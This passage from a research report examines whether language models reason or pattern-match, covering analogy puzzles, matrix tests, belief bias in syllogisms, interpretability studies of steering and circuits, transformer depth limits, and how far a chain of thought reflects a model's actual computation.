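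Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the problems require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes after p, not that p is the 21st letter. They also asked the models for the letter before or after a given one. Without running any code, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. It could therefore find adjacent letters, but often didn't apply this ability within an analogy.

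This is a good answer for problems about the next letter but a weaker one for sorting, which requires comparing letters that may be far apart in the list. Code also helped least on sorting and on replacing out-of-place letters, so difficulty with counting can't be the main reason for those errors either.

Some models also revert to the ordinary alphabet in a simpler task that involves no analogy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a task in which models must sort words using a new alphabetical order. Some models understood the new order correctly but still sorted by the English one. Some failures on letter-string analogies with shuffled alphabets may therefore come from a general difficulty in suppressing a well-learned sequence.

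Models may find letter analogies easier when they follow the alphabet's usual direction as well as its usual order. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small open models largely solved problems like "abc becomes abd" after seeing two examples, but had more trouble with "bcd becomes acd", which moves a letter backwards. On the backward problems, the Gemma model with two examples got the changed letter right only 24% of the time and the unchanged last letter right every time. It had apparently learned which letter to change but couldn't reliably step backwards through the alphabet.

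### Words mapped to symbols

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) gave models and 194 people, mostly undergraduates, puzzles that combine word meanings with symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square. The best models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B, all now outdated. None did significantly worse than people on the basic version of the puzzles.

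The researchers then altered the puzzles. Adding an irrelevant row, such as "pillow", lowered everyone's scores by about 25 points. Changing the order of the rows had no visible effect on people's scores but significantly lowered all three models' scores.

Unrelated words also affected the models more than they affected people. When the researchers removed the words, leaving only symbols, people and GPT-4 completed about 90% of the patterns and Claude 3 about 80%. In another version, the researchers used random words, such as "banana" and "fireplace", which a solver can ignore to complete the same pattern. People did so fairly well, but GPT-4 scored about 60 points lower than on the basic version and Claude 3 about 50 points lower. Only eight people took the random-word version, though six others took a similar one with reordered rows.

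A second experiment gave clear evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. The solver had to work out which properties of a word determined its symbols. For example, a horse might be four asterisks and an ant six exclamation marks, where the number of symbols is the number of legs and the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal. GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time when only categories mattered, but 20 to 30% of the time when numbers did. It also failed a check in which it only had to produce the right number of characters, with no analogy to solve. Claude 3 did as well as people in all four versions of the task. GPT-4 did better than people when two categories mattered at once, by about 70% to 40%.

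Musker and colleagues think their results support both sides of the dispute. GPT-4's trouble with numbers supports Webb and colleagues' view that a separate weakness can hide an ability to make analogies. But trouble with counting doesn't explain why the order of the rows or a few random words matter so much. Musker and colleagues suggest the models may be competent at analogy but use different mechanisms from people.

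### Larger and noisier matrices

Matrix puzzles provide evidence about reasoning models too. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, described each panel of a Raven's puzzle by numbers for properties such as size and colour. Here is a small puzzle of the same kind:

> Row 1: (2,7,4), (8,7,4), (5,7,4)
> Row 2: (5,1,6), (2,1,6), (8,1,6)
> Row 3: (8,3,9), (5,3,9), ?

The model chooses the missing panel from eight options. The panels in each row start with 2, 5 and 8 in some order, so the missing panel starts with 2. The other two numbers stay the same within a row, so the answer is (2,3,9). In other puzzles, the numbers rise or fall steadily, or one panel is the sum or difference of the others in its row.

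In the enlarged version, each row has ten panels instead of three and the numbers go up to 999. The reasoning models' scores changed little. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 81.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 80.6% to 82.8%. Since familiar small grids were not much easier for them, they can't have depended heavily on memorised puzzles.

GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, scored a respectable-looking 76.6% on the enlarged puzzles with the help of 21 prompts per puzzle. But it found the right value for only 8.4% of the properties that followed a sum or difference rule. The answer options explain how both figures can be true. The eight panels combine two possible values for each of three properties. Two of the properties can follow an arithmetic rule, each with a probability of ¼. If a solver handles every other rule perfectly and picks the right value under an arithmetic rule with probability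 a, its chance of choosing the right panel is

(¾ + a/4)²

A solver that guessed between the two values whenever it met an arithmetic rule would have a = ½ and score 76.6%, which matches GPT-4's score.

On arithmetic rules, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 picked the right value 61% and 66% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With these accuracies, the formula predicts total scores of 81.4% and 83.6%, close to the actual ones, so nearly all their mistakes were on arithmetic rules. Camposampiero and colleagues contrast the reasoning models' average of 63% on these rules with 4% for ordinary models, but the ordinary models evidently had to produce the value themselves rather than pick it, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

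Adding nine numbers is easy for a reasoning model. Working out that the tenth number is their sum is probably harder, because the nine numbers look random and the prompt doesn't list the possible rules. In a standard puzzle, the third panel is the sum of the first two. A model that has learned only this form of the rule has to extend it to longer rows, which is a kind of analogy.

The researchers also made the puzzles noisier by adding ten random numbers to every panel and replacing each definite value with three neighbouring values and their probabilities.

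| Enlarged puzzle | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten random numbers per panel | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Both | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If the two kinds of noise lowered scores independently, o3-mini would score about 65% and DeepSeek-R1 about 59% with both present. Both models scored far lower, which suggests that the combination overwhelmed them in some way.

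Camposampiero and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can't explore several uncertain outcomes at once, but the puzzles don't require this. The true value always has a probability above one half, so a solver can keep the most probable value of each property, discard the others and solve the puzzle as before. The models either missed this simplification or couldn't carry it out on so much text. If the random numbers were uncertain too, a puzzle with 37 panels (including the answer options) and 13 numbers in each would contain 1,443 values, each with a probability.

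Running out of tokens may account for some of o3-mini's failures. It wrote 18,500 tokens on average in the combined version, with a limit of 25,000, and the scoring treated a missing answer as a choice of the first panel. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,100 tokens, fewer than it used with the random numbers alone. It seems to have reasoned less on the harder task, as the models in the Apple experiments did on large puzzles.

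Both models are outdated, and the newest ones score far higher on grid puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2, though their abilities may still be uneven. *ARCANA* (2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and people on visual analogies, and scores the analogy a model draws separately from its final answer. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate in a category about animals, while GPT-5.2 was better in several categories that need more precise manipulation.

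### Stating the rule before applying it

A model can answer an analogy immediately, or it can write down the rule first and then apply it. In *LOGIDYNAMICS*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared these two methods in ten models, along with ordinary chain of thought, which lets the model choose how to reason. They call the first method inductive and the second abductive and deductive, because in the second the model proposes a hypothesis and then works out what follows. These names describe the instructions, and a model that answers immediately may not be inferring a general rule.

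| Puzzles | Answer format | Answer at once | Chain of thought | State the rule, then apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Multiple choice | 55.7% | 58.1% | 59.1% |
| Image analogies | Multiple choice | 38.9% | 51.5% | 53.9% |
| Number matrices | Multiple choice | 28.6% | 35.0% | 37.7% |
| Word analogies | Written | 23.4% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Number matrices | Written | 19.2% | 8.7% | 11.3% |

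On multiple-choice questions, stating the rule before answering helped models most on images and matrices, and very little on words. It helped more on hard questions (12 points) than on easy ones (8 points). But when models had to write the missing panel of a matrix, they did better by answering at once.

Zheng and colleagues traced this reversal to the first step, finding the rule. The models were much worse at this than at applying a rule, and a wrong rule leads to a wrong answer. Answer options help a model find the rule because they limit what the rule can produce. The researchers also think long explanations disrupted the pattern of examples in the prompt, which a model can otherwise continue without stating the rule.

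The disadvantage may not apply to reasoning models, which check their hypotheses and try again. The researchers tested several on List Function, where the solver infers a rule that turns one list of numbers into another, a task that is more induction than analogy. OpenAI's o1 got 77% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 69%. o1 averaged 5.5 rounds of proposing and checking a rule on hard problems, compared with 2.7 on easy ones. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, rose from 57% to 70% when the researchers had it propose and check hypotheses repeatedly.

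### Exam scores and altered puzzles

Exam analogies are easier for language models in part because they mostly use familiar words and relations that appear often in training text. GPT-3 outscored the estimated average of high school students on analogies from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Lewis and Mitchell left word analogies out of their study because language models solve them easily, probably as a result of how the models represent words. Exams also supply answer options. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on word analogies was more than twice as high with options as without, although strict marking of written answers may exaggerate the difference.

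A model can therefore score high on exams and still do much worse on altered puzzles, because the altered puzzles remove familiar material and often the answer options too. The drops are harder to interpret as evidence about reasoning. Difficulty with counting explains GPT-4's failures with legs and asterisks, and probably some of its failures with shuffled alphabets. It doesn't explain the effect of moving the gap in a matrix, reordering the rows of a puzzle or changing which story comes first. Those changes don't alter the relations, so sensitivity to them fits this report's definition of pattern matching.

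However, most of the models that showed this sensitivity had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out a shuffled alphabet, look up the next letter and check the result, or fill in a matrix in any order. These extra steps could make the model more robust even if its immediate answers would still depend on familiar patterns. They don't guarantee robustness, since GPT-5.2 lost 14 points on the ARC puzzles when symbols replaced the usual digits.

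Current models' wrong answers would be more informative than their scores. Researchers could give them problems like p d i c, allowing a chain of thought but no code. A model that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would tend to answer p d i d, while one that identifies the relation but miscounts would tend to answer p d i e. Asking separately for the letter after c in the problem's alphabet would show whether the model can do the lookup.

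## Measurements inside the network and limits from theory

Altering a puzzle's symbols can show that irrelevant features affect a model's answer, but not how. Researchers looking for the cause inside open-weight models have found that the models represent the validity of an argument in much the same way as the truth of a statement, which may help explain belief bias. Theoretical work also shows that a network can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces its next word, so it has to write out long inferences.

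### Reading and altering a concept

A token's activations are the numbers that represent it after each layer. Researchers treat them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

To find how a model represents validity, researchers give it many arguments and record the activations at the last token before its answer. They then subtract the average for arguments it calls invalid from the average for those it calls valid:

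v = μ(valid) − μ(invalid)

If this direction affects the answer, adding v when the model is about to answer "invalid" should make it answer "valid". Researchers call this steering. In activation patching, they run the model on two slightly different texts, copy some activations from one run into the other and see whether the answer changes. They can also disable a component, for example by replacing its output with an average, to test whether the answer depends on it.

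These interventions are necessary because a network can hold information without using it. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found attention heads that represent a concept such as "antonym" across languages and question formats, but many of them had little effect on the model's answers.

### Validity and plausibility

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged the validity of syllogisms about ten sets of related things, such as labradors, dogs and canines. In a separate task, they judged whether conclusions were true without seeing any premises.

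The researchers measured belief bias as the gain in accuracy when an argument's validity matches the believability of its conclusion. They calculated this gain separately for valid and invalid arguments, then averaged the two, so that a constant preference for one answer would not affect the result.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, answering at once | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
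|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 97.7% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Belief bias, in points | 34.8 | 9.5 | 21.3 | 1.7 |

Steering along the validity direction reversed nearly every validity judgement when the researchers applied it in late layers, but almost none when they applied it in early ones. The same was true of plausibility. The two directions also overlapped. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two models in the table. Validity had a cosine of only −0.17 to 0.13 with two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another.

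Because of the overlap, steering along one direction also moves the activations along the other. If the two vectors were equally long and had a cosine of 0.6, adding the plausibility vector would move a typical "invalid" activation 60% of the way to the "valid" average, just past the midpoint. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering with the wrong concept reversed more than three quarters of the answers.

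However, the overlap may not be specific to logic. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so the shared direction could partly represent any favourable verdict. The controls don't rule this out, because "harmless" and "broader" are not verdicts on whether something is correct. Judging whether sums are correct would be a better control.

To see whether overlap predicts belief bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 57 combinations of model and prompt:

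bias = −0.26 + 0.557 × cosine + 0.188 × d

Here d is 1 if the model answers at once and 0 if it writes a chain of thought, and a bias of 1 means that plausibility fully determines the answer. Raising the cosine by 0.1 adds about 6 points of bias, while answering at once adds 19. The link between overlap and bias is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its size is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.10 to 1.01, and the data come from only three model families.

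Overlap also can't explain why a chain of thought reduces the bias, because the overlap was about the same with and without one. In the researchers' plots, fewer activations lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model uses a chain of thought. A small shift caused by plausibility would then change fewer answers, which may explain the reduction.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias from immediate answers. They took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so errors became more evenly spread but were almost as common as before. For Qwen3-14B, they report that the bias fell from 21.3 points to 4.3 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. However, 96.70% is also the accuracy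 in their main results for this model with a chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. They haven't tested this.

### A circuit for simple syllogisms

Steering shows that a direction affects the answer, but not how the network works out the answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it texts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared its scores for C and B as the next word. It reached C in four stages:

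1. Some attention heads match "all A are" to the first premise and favour B, the word that followed it there.
2. Others detect that B, the middle term, occurs twice.
3. A head in a middle layer uses this information to lower B's score.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

Disabling these heads worsened performance, and keeping only these heads restored it. The result also held when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "all" with "each".

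But this circuit probably does not check validity. "All A are B" is also a valid conclusion, since it repeats the first premise. The experiment therefore shows how the model chooses a new conclusion over a repeated one, not how it chooses a valid conclusion over an invalid one. A harder test would be "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". The correct answer is still B, but a model that only suppressed the repeated term would answer C. This is the same fallacy as concluding that roses are flowers because both need water.

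GPT-2 Medium also failed on most other forms. Of the 15 that are valid without the existence assumption, it preferred the right word more than 60% of the time on only four, none of which contains a negation. On eight, it did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

When the premises used real words, the circuit alone restored much of the model's performance if they were true, but not if they were false, as in "all people are blond". Changing the subject, A, should not affect whether C or B is right. With letters it had no effect on average, but with real words it weakened the model's preference for C, though the size of the effect varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit. They found similar suppression in several other models, all with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

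Longer deductions have received less attention. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads involved in multi-step deduction and found that disabling them hurt performance much more than disabling random ones. Performance also fell on MMLU, which largely tests general knowledge, so these heads probably contribute to more than deduction.

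### Steering towards abstract arguments

Models show little belief bias when letters replace the words in a syllogism. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to produce the same effect inside the network. They trained small helper networks, called Abstractors, to take the activations for "all flowers need water" and predict those for an abstract version, "all X need Y". They then blended the prediction â into the original activations a:

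a′ = (1 − α)a + αâ

Each model's score was its accuracy × (1 − belief bias). In English, the average score for six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rose from 58 to 97. Chain-of-thought prompting raised it only to 72.

But the Abstractors may do more than remove content. During training, they learned to match abstract arguments of the same validity and avoid those of the opposite validity, so an Abstractor could learn to recognise valid forms itself and pass the result to the model. This would explain why steered models did better on worded syllogisms than unsteered ones did on abstract syllogisms. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of abstract syllogisms right without steering and about 96% of worded ones with it. The dataset has only 24 logical forms, so testing the Abstractors on forms left out of their training would help show whether they recognise validity themselves.

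Maraia and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought often preserves belief bias, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues found that it removed most of the bias. Three models appear in both studies. Their chain-of-thought scores are below, with the second study's results converted to the scale of the first.

| Model | Maraia and colleagues | Bertolazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 | 76.5 |
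| Gemma 3 12B | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.1 | 96.8 |

The largest disagreement is over Qwen3-14B, the only one of the three trained to write long chains of thought. Maraia and colleagues asked for answers within a few sentences and capped replies at 512 tokens, which may have cut its reasoning short. Their result shows that a brief explanation doesn't reliably remove the bias, but it is weak evidence about reasoning models that can think for as long as they need. Some weaker models hardly benefit, such as Mistral 7B, which rose only from 30 to 34.

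### Induction, analogy and abduction

Most studies of this kind cover syllogisms and small open models, since outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed ones. The main exception for induction is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which studied Llama 3 70B. The model received two examples of a pattern such as "cup tree cup", then had to complete a third, such as "lamp road". It got 95% right with random words, which it could not have done using memorized word associations.

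Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads. The first labels each word by its role, so that "cup tree cup" becomes A B A. The second predicts the next role from the examples, and the third finds the word with that role in the new sequence. To test this, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. Copying activations from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that fitted the other pattern. Disabling any of the three groups reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero.

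The first two groups also retained some information about the words themselves. The researchers suggest that this could explain why content affects reasoning, but they didn't test this explanation.

Whether a network develops such a mechanism depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns, then altered the activations that represented a word's role and recorded how often the answer changed to fit the other pattern. This happened 5% of the time with 100 different words and two patterns, although the network could solve new problems, and 95% of the time with ten patterns.

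In another experiment, each word appeared in only one role during training. The networks were almost perfect on new problems of the same kind, but altering the role had almost no effect. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed. A high score can therefore come from either rules or word associations, and only unfamiliar problems or internal measurements can show which. Some networks that at first lacked the symbolic mechanism developed it after much longer training.

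*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". It kept only problems for which the model could name both authors but couldn't guess the answer without the first pair. Failures often occurred when the activations lacked the relation "author of", but models also failed to apply the relation when it was present. Replacing the first pair with one that had worked in another problem changed the outcome in at most 38% of failures. In the remaining cases, moving activations between positions in the text corrected up to another 38%. People usually find it harder to identify the relation than to apply it. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, so doing so might remove much of this difficulty.

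Abduction is the largest gap in this research. Salimi and colleagues leave the search for its circuits to future research. Comparing those circuits with the ones for deduction and induction could show whether models find explanations by combining existing components or by using separate ones. This can't be determined from test scores alone.

### What a network can compute in one pass

Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A network with 64 layers can therefore perform at most 64 layers of dependent computation before it produces a token, however long or difficult the question is, though it can do a great deal in parallel within each layer.

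Complexity theory shows that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass if their depth is fixed and their numbers have limited precision. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of components, including ones that count their inputs. Suppose a model is given a list of rearrangements of five cups and must say where each cup ends up. Under a widely held assumption about complexity classes, no such transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length.

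A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. After each rearrangement, it can write down the new order, which becomes part of its input and goes through all the layers again. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 64,000 layers of dependent computation. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time.

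Some problems that look sequential can be solved in parallel. In a chain of opposites, for example, the answer depends only on whether the number of opposites is odd or even, and a shallow network can count them in parallel. Failure on a long chain therefore doesn't always mean that the network is too shallow. Depth also doesn't explain belief bias in syllogisms, which take only a step or two. The theory describes what the best possible network of a given depth can do, and training may produce a network that can do much less.

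### Facts recalled in sequence

A simple way to measure dependent steps is to ask for facts that build on each other. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, or hops, because Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models such questions and required an immediate answer. In some tests, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

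| Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with filler | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 46% | 60% | 17% | 31% |
| Three hops | 18% | 34% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 scored 10% on two hops and 4% on three. No model did much better than chance on four hops. These tests date from January 2026, so newer models may do better.

Accumulated errors alone would not produce such a steep decline. If Gemini 3 Pro's 60% accuracy on two-hop questions reflected a constant success rate of 77% per hop, the model would get 46% right on three hops and 36% on four. The actual drop is faster, as one would expect if the network ran out of layers, although the longer questions may also contain harder facts.

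Another comparison points to the order of the steps as the problem. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers 89% of the time, which lets it look up both at once. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it got only 36% right. The extra lookup can't start until the sum is known. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and some hidden reasoning may have raised its scores.)

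Accuracy also depends on where the facts are. When the prompt included tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. Smaller models struggle even with the facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing when they had to follow one link and then find a birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%.

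Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine one with a fact from their earlier training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models generalise reliably only if the second hop resembles those in training. One possible reason is that the network identifies the first answer only in its middle layers, while the information it needs for the second hop may be stored in earlier layers. The paper proposes running the text through the same layers repeatedly, so that the network can use that information after it has identified the first answer.

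### The chain of thought as a record

The depth limit gives some reason to trust a long chain of thought. In an ordinary transformer, information from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, so the model must write some intermediate results into the text when a calculation needs more dependent steps than one pass allows. A reader may not recognise those results, and the text can omit anything the network can compute in one pass.

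This hidden part can be substantial. Filler unrelated to the question, such as counting to 300, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions by 14 points. Filler adds no layers, so the gain must come from extra parallel computation, which a reader could not see in the filler itself.

Short problems such as syllogisms offer the weakest guarantee, because a model can settle on the answer before it writes anything. In an example from Maraia and colleagues, the premises are that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion is that no birds are cows. The model called this invalid argument valid, explaining that a bird is not a mammal. That is true, and adding it as a premise would make the argument valid, but it isn't one of the premises given.

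This explanation is logically invalid, but it may accurately record how the model reached its verdict, since it includes the outside knowledge that probably caused the mistake. The model may instead have accepted the conclusion because it was true and then written a justification. Editing the chain of thought would help distinguish these possibilities. If deleting the sentence about birds and letting the model continue changed its verdict, the verdict depended on that sentence. If the verdict stayed the same, the model may have reached it some other way or supplied the missing fact again without writing it down.
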